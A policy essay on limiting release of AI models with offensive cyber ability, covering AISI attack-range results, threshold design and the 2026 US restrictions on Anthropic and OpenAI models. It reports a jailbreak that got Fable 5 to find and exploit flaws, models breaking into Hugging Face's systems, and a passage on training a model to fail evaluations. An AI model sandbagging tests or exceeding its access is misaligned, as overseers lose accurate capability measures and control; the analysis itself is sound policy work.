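Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders more than attackers. Engineers can often write a repair within weeks, many programs install it automatically, and attackers have a good chance of finding the flaw on their own. This is why security researchers usually warn the software's maker privately, wait for a repair, and then publish. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system. Some viruses are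 harder still to defend against, because scientists have no vaccine for them. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because publishing a design for a uranium centrifuge does not help people protect themselves from a bomb.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded in 2020 that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They were thinking of misuse that exploits social habits engineers can't fix the way they fix code, such as trusting a fake phone call in the voice of a company's chief executive. The case for releasing models that find software flaws looks stronger, because defenders have the best remedies for those flaws. But repairs lagged behind the discovery of flaws in Project Glasswing's first weeks and have not caught up since.

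By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had told the maintainers of open-source software about 5,087 flaws, according to its vulnerability dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Maintainers had patched 629 of them, or about one in eight. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes, but he included only entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list. Both figures probably understate the progress, partly because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside review, and some of those may be false alarms.

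Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In the first three weeks of Anthropic's Claude Security service, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They used Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, so these repairs didn't depend on exclusive access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported that Project Glasswing as a whole had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, but that count doesn't measure how many people are safer.

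Users also have little time to install a finished patch. Aspen Digital cites data showing that attackers now start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw in less than a day on average. The median time to fully resolve flaws on the US government's list of those already under attack has risen from 32 days to 43. Aspen Digital concludes that the government should focus on giving tools, training and guidance to the operators of critical infrastructure. The evidence supports that priority. It doesn't show that delay is useless, but a delay helps defenders much less when nobody pays for the repairs.

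### Why the time runs out

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, bases a strategy on the adaptation buffer, the time defenders have to prepare. She was responding to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from malicious users indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, securing model weights and strengthening safeguards.

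Toner objects that the cost of matching any given level of AI performance falls quickly, even though the best model in the world gets more expensive to train each year. A government that wants to watch the most advanced models can concentrate on the few companies with enormous computing clusters. But to stop people from getting help with an attack on the power grid, it has to control a fixed level of ability, which more and more people can afford. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with a few enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

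Toner therefore thinks that lasting non-proliferation would be both ineffective and a threat to freedom, but she supports modest delays before an ability becomes widespread. Better forecasts can also give defenders more time by letting them start earlier. For cyberattacks, she suggests helping infrastructure operators change their security practices, building new abilities into defensive software, and planning for recovery. For biology, her examples include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, and monitoring disease.

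Toner also admits that the strategy could fail. Several threats could arrive within a few years, or a new technique could suddenly make already-downloaded models much better at hacking. A supporter of stricter controls could argue that every extra month would count in either case. Toner answers that the controls would have to become steadily more intrusive to keep working.

Kapoor and Narayanan share this worry. To keep an ability restricted after others have matched it, a government has to extend the controls to open-weight models and ordinary API access, and perhaps to the movement of researchers. They note that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later undid most of those limits, and encryption now protects online banking. They also note that automated tools have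 found software flaws at superhuman scale for years. These tools were freely available, and defenders made them part of their normal work.

Neither precedent settles the matter, because encryption is mainly a protective technology and the older tools couldn't plan and carry out an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier changes were painful, with teenagers able to bring down major websites, and that testing before release could give defenders useful time. So they and Toner agree with many supporters of mandates about a short delay, and disagree mostly about what happens when it ends. Toner and *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) both call for preparation alongside limits on models, because the limits won't last.

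### A worked example

A simple model shows how the length of a restriction affects its value. Let h be the monthly harm that misuse would cause without a restriction, and q the share of that harm that occurs anyway because of jailbreaks, false accounts and other leaks. The restriction lasts T months. After L months, an equivalent model appears that the government can't control, and from then on the restriction prevents nothing. Legitimate users lose c for every month that they have to wait. Then

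harm avoided = h(1 − q) × min(T, L)

cost = cT.

In an invented example, h is $2 billion, q is 0.3 and c is $0.8 billion. The restriction then prevents $1.4 billion of harm in each month that it works.

| Months restricted (T) | Months until an uncontrolled equivalent (L) | Harm avoided ($ billion) | Cost ($ billion) | Net benefit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 5.6 | 3.2 | +2.4 |
| 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.4 | −0.8 |
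| 4 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | −0.4 |

Extending the restriction from four months to eight doubles the cost and prevents no further harm. When L is four months, the policy breaks even at seven months. If q rises above 0.6, a restriction of any length loses money, because it causes more harm than it prevents even in the months when it prevents some.

Officials won't know in advance how long it will take for an equivalent model to appear (L). AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier, but a single new release can change such an estimate. Suppose L is equally likely to be two months or six. A fixed four-month restriction then has an expected net benefit of $1.0 billion, and a fixed two-month restriction has one of $1.2 billion. If officials could end the restriction as soon as an equivalent appeared, the expected net benefit would be $2.4 billion. A mandate with regular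 reviews and a quick way to end the restriction is therefore worth more than one with a fixed end date, provided that officials actually end it when an equivalent appears.

The model leaves out the lasting gains from preparation. A flaw that engineers repair during the delay stays repaired after the restriction ends. In the last row of the table, repairs that prevented just over $0.4 billion of later harm would turn the loss into a gain. The model also omits very unlikely catastrophes. If unrestricted access created a one-in-a-thousand chance each month of a $1 trillion disaster, h would rise from $2 billion to $3 billion, and the last row would change from −$0.4 billion to +$1.0 billion. Nobody can measure such a small probability well, so two careful people could put different numbers into the formula and reach opposite conclusions.

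Other omissions make a restriction look better than it is. Gomes argues that people who lose access may move to providers with less oversight, which would raise q over time. Most importantly, the model's baseline is no restriction, while a government has to compare a mandate with what the developer would have done anyway. If the developer in the first row would have waited three months voluntarily, the mandate adds only the fourth month, worth $0.6 billion before subtracting the cost of running the scheme.

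## How can a government decide which systems are dangerous enough?

A restriction is justified only for a model that would do serious harm without it, so a government needs a way to identify those models. It uses a trigger, a fact about the model or its developer that brings the rule into force. Possible triggers are the computing power used in training, scores on tests of dangerous skills, the developer's revenue, the model's rank among current models, and evidence that people have already used the model to do harm. None of these is the same as danger, so a company can escape the rule by changing the fact that triggers it without making the model less dangerous.

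### Training compute

The first US attempt relied on the amount of computation used to train a model. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that trained models above a set threshold. Until the department wrote more detailed conditions, the threshold was 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication), or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report safety test results, among other things, but could still release their models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

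Compute has one great advantage, which is that a company knows the figure before training starts. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about

6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^25 operations,

just under the order's main line. Officials can check such a figure against the number of chips the company used and how long they ran. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, so lawmakers use it as a rough measure of ability.

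The measure is easy to get around. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that raise a model's ability without a matching rise in counted compute. One is to use an existing model to teach a new one, which can cut the new model's training compute to as little as about a tenth. A company whose planned model needed 3 × 10^26 operations could train it with 3 × 10^25 and not have to report it. Enlarging a smaller trained model instead of training from scratch saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. The order also left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. These are all ordinary engineering methods, so a company might end up below the reporting threshold without trying to.

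The fourth technique is to spend more compute when people use the model, for example by letting it work longer on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute at this stage usually makes up for using about 100 times less in training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) notes that many such methods stop helping after a point, and suggests a second, lower threshold for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. No government seems to have adopted the idea. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute rules and found that all of them counted only training compute.

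A fixed compute threshold also becomes less useful over time, because it comes to cover many ordinary models while dangerous ones can be trained with too little compute to reach it. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26 operations, so the order's main threshold apparently covered no models a few weeks before its repeal. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts two public models above it by April 2025 and forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. The compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates collected in *The Closing Window* (2026). Even at the slowest of those rates, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later.

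*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". This is a strong argument against using compute to decide which models to restrict, but a weaker one against using it to decide which models to test, where a mistake does much less harm.

### Revenue and rank

Revenue shows whether a developer can afford tests, security staff and lawyers. California's 2025 law SB 53 therefore reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed, instead covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

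Revenue is close to useless as evidence of danger. A state-funded laboratory or a new company could publish the weights of a dangerous model without having sold anything. A larger company could avoid a revenue threshold by putting the model in a subsidiary, unless the law counts the whole group's revenue. Last year's accounts also cover a period before the model came out. As the market grows and prices rise, a threshold fixed in dollars covers more companies, whether or not their models have become more dangerous. A law can reasonably use revenue to exempt small firms from some paperwork, but a small firm with a model that can break into power grids should not be exempt from a restriction.

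A threshold set relative to other models doesn't go out of date the way a fixed number does, because it rises as the field advances. Kumar and Manning considered a rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that the rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, a range steady enough for a testing office to plan its staffing. A government could also rank models by test scores instead of training compute.

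But a model's rank doesn't measure what an attacker could do with it. A rank rule would cover the best models even if they were all harmless. When better models appear, the rule stops covering older ones, even though their hacking skills are unchanged and their price has probably fallen. Johnson (2026) reported in August, in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, that researchers were increasingly worried about these cheaper models. Companies can also exploit the way the ranking is defined. If it counts every model, a company can stay just below the cutoff, which rises as its rivals build better models. If it counts only released models, a laboratory can use its best one internally without any review.

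### Evidence of actual harm

A government could wait to judge a model dangerous until people have used it to do damage. This avoids having to forecast harm, but the evidence comes late. On 3 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a coming surge in attacks, although experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws that AI was uncovering, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements don't measure exactly the same thing, but they suggest that attacks had been rising for weeks before officials could report it. If the model behind the rise had been open-weight, copies would already have been in circulation.

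It may also be impossible to tell which model was responsible for an attack. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers the NCSC described combined freely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". None of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Restricting the latest frontier model would have done little to prevent most of this activity. Victims often don't disclose attacks, and a company that stores few records of how customers use its model will have little to report.

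Harm is a better trigger for tightening access to a hosted model, because the operator can still restrict access after the harm occurs. Harm from one model can also be a sign of problems with the next. After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of the work on an unreleased model called Astra, to improve isolation and monitoring.

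### Measured capability

The most direct method is to set a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which extra duties begin. Cybersecurity has the best-developed tests. The simplest are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model breaks into a small system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could do before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

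A real attack strings dozens of such steps together, so AISI also builds ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must work through by itself. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, where AISI planted a weak route for the model to find. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. The model got stuck on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model, which solved both ranges, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

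AISI then built Zero Energy, the network of a fictional research company, with help from the security firm SpecterOps and a design review by the NCSC. The network has separate zones for office work, management and research, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. Each model started at an attacker's computer without login details and was told only to gain administrator control of the research zone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models did so in every completed run.

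| Range and date | Model | Runs solved | Median time and cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April 2026 | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones, May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| Cooling Tower, May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not given |
| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
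| Zero Energy, December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

The twelfth GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an unrelated fault. The best run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its earlier ranges.

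The conditions favoured the attacker. OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, watched for intruders or responded to them. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that a Windows feature protecting stored credentials was off for technical reasons, and that the software lacked patches from September onwards. AISI had also set up a router wrongly, which let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, as if they already had a foothold.

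### From a test range to a real network

Even in only 12 runs, a perfect score suggests a high success rate. A model with a true rate of 78% would have only about a 5% chance of solving Zero Energy 12 times in a row, so the real rate under those conditions is probably higher. The April result is much less precise. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, using a 95% confidence interval.

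Even the lower scores are alarming if an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. This calculation works in a range because a failed attempt has no consequences there. On a live network, a failed attempt may set off an alarm, and the defenders may close the route before the next one. AISI's ranges have had no such defenders, so the results can't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access or do lasting damage.

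Zero Energy also differs from real targets because it is small and has no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. A real company offers more ways in, but also more to search through. The costs in the table cover only computing. A criminal would also need a model without safeguards and a way to make money from the break-in.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could all improve on them. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) shows how much the software can matter. The firm had 18 models attack a defended network, giving them only a computer on which to type commands. Each score was the average of two marks, one for finding software flaws and one for how far the model got into the network. Claude Mythos came first with 80, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. Booz Allen then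 gave Sonnet a harness, which is software that connects a model to tools and memory and keeps it on task, and Sonnet's performance rivalled that of Mythos. The firm sells cyber defence, and The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* (2026) points out contradictory statements in the report about which models found a genuine unknown flaw. Still, a government that judged Sonnet 5 by its score or rank without a harness could have cleared it.

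This means a developer could game the test by giving the testers a weak harness, a small budget or an early version of the model, or by training the model to fail the kind of task the developer expects in the test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, but AISI notes that more time or different prompts might have changed that. Testers therefore need to bring their own harness and set their own budget. Even then, a result that shows no danger can become outdated if somebody writes a better harness after the release.

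Tests become outdated even faster. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range, and the first models to solve it did so the first time it was used. A range that every new model can finish no longer distinguishes dangerous models from very dangerous ones. Results for the same model also differ between tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A law that named one of these tests would need to give someone the power to replace that test within months.

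### The companies' own thresholds

Companies already set their own capability thresholds. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). These frameworks set the level of ability at which a company has to test a system further or add safeguards.

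OpenAI gives a model its top rating, "Critical", if the model can either find unknown flaws and write working exploits for them in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out this level for Astra, and it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it gave a model the rating for the first time.

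Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have contained the answers, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In sessions led by human experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

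In the same document, OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. In the company's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra itself did not refuse about one in twelve, though other filters may have stopped some of those. Deciding whether this is acceptable means judging risks to other people. OpenAI made that judgement, after writing the standard and running most of the tests, and it stood to lose sales if it found the safeguards inadequate.

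OpenAI gave its own model the worst possible rating, "Critical", and delayed parts of its development. AISI's December results support that rating, particularly on the second condition, and a company knows its model better than any outsider. But AISI published its results three months after OpenAI made its decision. The rating meant that OpenAI had to wait some weeks and pay for extra safeguards, but it also advertised how capable the model was. If "Critical" meant a legal ban on release, a company would have a much stronger reason to rate a borderline model only "High", the level below. OpenAI's candour under a voluntary system is therefore weak evidence of how companies would grade themselves under a mandate.

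Companies also respond differently to similar abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the arguments of sceptics of the alarm about Mythos, who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Only Anthropic withheld its model, so a government that simply enforced each developer's own framework would apply different rules to much the same danger. The obvious remedy is to write the threshold into a common standard and have an outside tester measure models against it. The company would supply the model and whatever evidence it has.

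### Testing errors and where to put the line

An independent test will still make mistakes, and when dangerous models are rare the mistakes add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 models come up for review and 4 of them are dangerous. The test flags 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average it flags

0.9 × 4 = 3.6 dangerous models and 0.1 × 36 = 3.6 harmless ones.

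So a flagged model is as likely to be harmless as dangerous, even though the test is right nine times out of ten. The test also misses an average of 0.4 dangerous models.

Officials can move the line. If they require a lower score for a flag, they miss fewer dangerous models and catch more harmless ones. The error rates for the other two lines here are invented as well:

| Line | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Dangerous models missed | Share of flags that are correct |
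|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (flags 98% of dangerous, 30% of harmless) | 3.92 | 10.80 | 0.08 | 27% |
| Middle (90% and 10%) | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0.40 | 50% |
| High (60% and 2%) | 2.40 | 0.72 | 1.60 | 77% |

The best line depends on what happens to a flagged model. If each missed dangerous model causes $3 billion of harm that a restriction would have prevented, and restricting a harmless model costs $0.2 billion, the errors cost about $2.4 billion with the low line, $1.9 billion with the middle one and $4.9 billion with the high one, so the middle line is best. But if a flag leads only to a closer examination that costs $0.02 billion, the low line is cheapest, at under $0.5 billion compared with about $1.3 billion for the middle one. A government can therefore use a low line when deciding which models to test, but it should be more certain that a model is dangerous before ordering a company to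 withhold it.

It can do both in sequence. If officials used the low line first and then gave the 14.7 flagged models a second test with the 90% and 10% rates, they would finally flag about 3.5 dangerous models and 1.1 harmless ones. About 77% of these final flags would be correct, as with the high line, but officials would miss only about 0.5 dangerous models instead of 1.6. Training compute could serve as an inexpensive first filter, provided that officials could also test a small model when they had reason to suspect it. The gain would shrink if both tests made the same mistakes, for instance because neither used a good harness.

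The share of flags that are correct depends as much on the number of dangerous models as on the quality of the test. If one of the 40 models were dangerous, the middle line would flag 0.9 dangerous models and 3.9 harmless ones on average, so only 19% of flags would be correct. If 20 were dangerous, it would flag 18 dangerous models and 2 harmless ones, so 90% would be correct. Flags become more likely to be correct as a dangerous ability spreads, but by then restricting any one model does less good because attackers can use another.

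Nobody knows a test's true error rates, because there is no agreed list of dangerous models to check it against. Publishing the method at least lets outsiders look for mistakes. AISI did this when it described its faulty router, but the US government keeps its benchmark classified.

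## What happened when the United States restricted frontier models in 2026?

The classified benchmark is part of Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order describes a voluntary process, but within four weeks officials had made Anthropic apply for licences for its two most capable models and had asked OpenAI to hold back its newest one. People still disagree about how voluntary the process is.

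### The order of 2 June

Trump almost signed an earlier version of the order in May. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026) reports that on 19 May the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office, briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies on a draft that would let intelligence and other agencies review advanced models before release. Several companies planned to send executives to a signing two days later, but Trump cancelled it. According to Fortune (2026), he disliked the text and did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (America's lead over China). The order he later signed allows a government preview of up to 30 days, down from the 90 days that officials had suggested, according to the Miami Herald.

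According to the text in the Federal Register, the process starts with the benchmark, which measures a model's hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If it will, the developer may give the government its preview and work with officials to choose the "other trusted partners" who get the model next. Because the preview comes before even a limited release like Project Glasswing, the public may wait much longer than 30 days.

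Section 3(c) of the order disclaims mandatory licensing, preclearance and permits, but the disclaimer covers only section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

The order also included defensive measures. It gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute patches. It also required agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

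The Congressional Research Service concluded in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that these provisions expand oversight without requiring formal licensing. It warned that the reviews could miss dangers if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short. The order gave agencies until 1 August to define a covered frontier model and design the framework, so the government had no agreed procedure when the first dispute began.

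### Fable 5 and Mythos 5 go offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, then found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

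On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies it as an "is-informed letter", which the department uses to tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Anthropic now had to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. This applied even to its own foreign staff in the United States, because US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

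Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic didn't comply, according to a Bloomberg report in the News Times (2026). The law firm Spencer Fane says the company had roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone and left its older ones running.

The letter gave the government's reason in general terms. Officials saw a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, as Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported from Reuters. It is for the courts to decide whether export law covers access to a hosted model, and a customer with employees in Canada soon sued.

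### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Anthropic responded the same evening with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws in it. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. Anthropic argued that recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It also repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

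Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

These results are good evidence that the examples in the report were not dangerous, but weaker evidence that the technique was not, because it might have found more in other code than the weaker models could. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but Anthropic had a lot to lose if it concluded otherwise.

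The administration, however, held that Amazon had raised a concern and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that other companies had also warned officials about jailbreaks. Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

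The worry about partners could explain a restriction on Mythos 5, and the jailbreak could explain one on Fable 5. Neither explains well why Anthropic had to cut off a British hospital or its own Canadian engineers. The reported parts of Lutnick's letters contain no evidence that anyone had misused either model.

The government and Anthropic were already in a separate dispute. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a designation Anthropic is challenging in court. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers therefore saw the June letter as punishment. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy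 in the administration, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by presenting its model as something close to a weapon.

### How the restrictions ended

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. In a second letter, he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 listed US institutions, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". He did not mention Fable 5, which remained unavailable.

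On 30 June a third letter removed the licence requirement for both models. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He added that the department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments, according to a Reuters report carried by DW.

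Anthropic published a longer list of promises. It promised to give officials early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to have its staff work alongside the government's testers. It also promised to provide computing power for government research and to share significant jailbreaks quickly. Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests.

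Anthropic says government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the new filter alone hardly explains why the government changed its mind. The promises about future models may have mattered as much.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic was still coordinating with officials over which other Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad, could have Mythos 5. By then OpenAI had restricted a model as well:

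| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Selected Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | Nobody outside Anthropic | Not yet released |
| 26 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | More than 100 approved US institutions | About 20 companies |
| 1 July | Public | Approved institutions, with talks about more | Limited preview |
| 9 July | Public | Approved institutions, with talks about more | Public |

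### GPT-5.6: a request before the launch

The Information reported that on 24 June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners because the government had requested it. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

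The preview opened two days later with about 20 companies, and accounts differ on who chose them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* stated that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, while Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved it. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer", which supports Axios' account.

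OpenAI had not rated GPT-5.6 Sol as exceptionally dangerous. In tests on the code behind Chrome and Firefox, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete one on its own. OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated attempts to break the model's safeguards. The company said it accepted the limited preview as the best route to a wide release, but that such a process should not "become the long-term default". OpenAI's own safety reason for releasing in phases was that tests can't cover every way people might combine a model with other tools.

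CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the company announced a public launch for 9 July. The preview had lasted 13 days. A White House official disputed the wording, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

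The White House still called participation voluntary, but that was harder to accept after CNBC reported in July that the government had to approve both companies' partner lists. The report relied on two unnamed sources, and officials made these decisions through a programme called Gold Eagle, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

The two episodes also split Trump's supporters in the technology industry. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". Critics pointed out that Chinese companies faced no such limits, and two security evaluations had found that Chinese systems matched the best American ones at cybersecurity. Others welcomed the government's involvement but wanted published rules. Mark Pincus, an investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI, complained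 of "a moving target" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

### The unpublished framework

Under the executive order, a more settled arrangement was due by August. On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through the framework with companies they had invited, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework.

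Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* cites them as saying that a covered frontier model has closed weights, state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework apparently doesn't define the last two terms clearly, so a developer may have to ask officials whether a model qualifies. This definition may also be broader than the order's, which was based on hacking ability alone.

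During the 30-day review, the framework would restrict internal use of the model as well as its release. The developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which would reduce the risk that the released version would differ from the approved one.

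The framework does not cover open-weight models and expressly disclaims any restriction on them after release. However, officials told the companies that they were considering extending it to open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), a report in the conservative Daily Signal.

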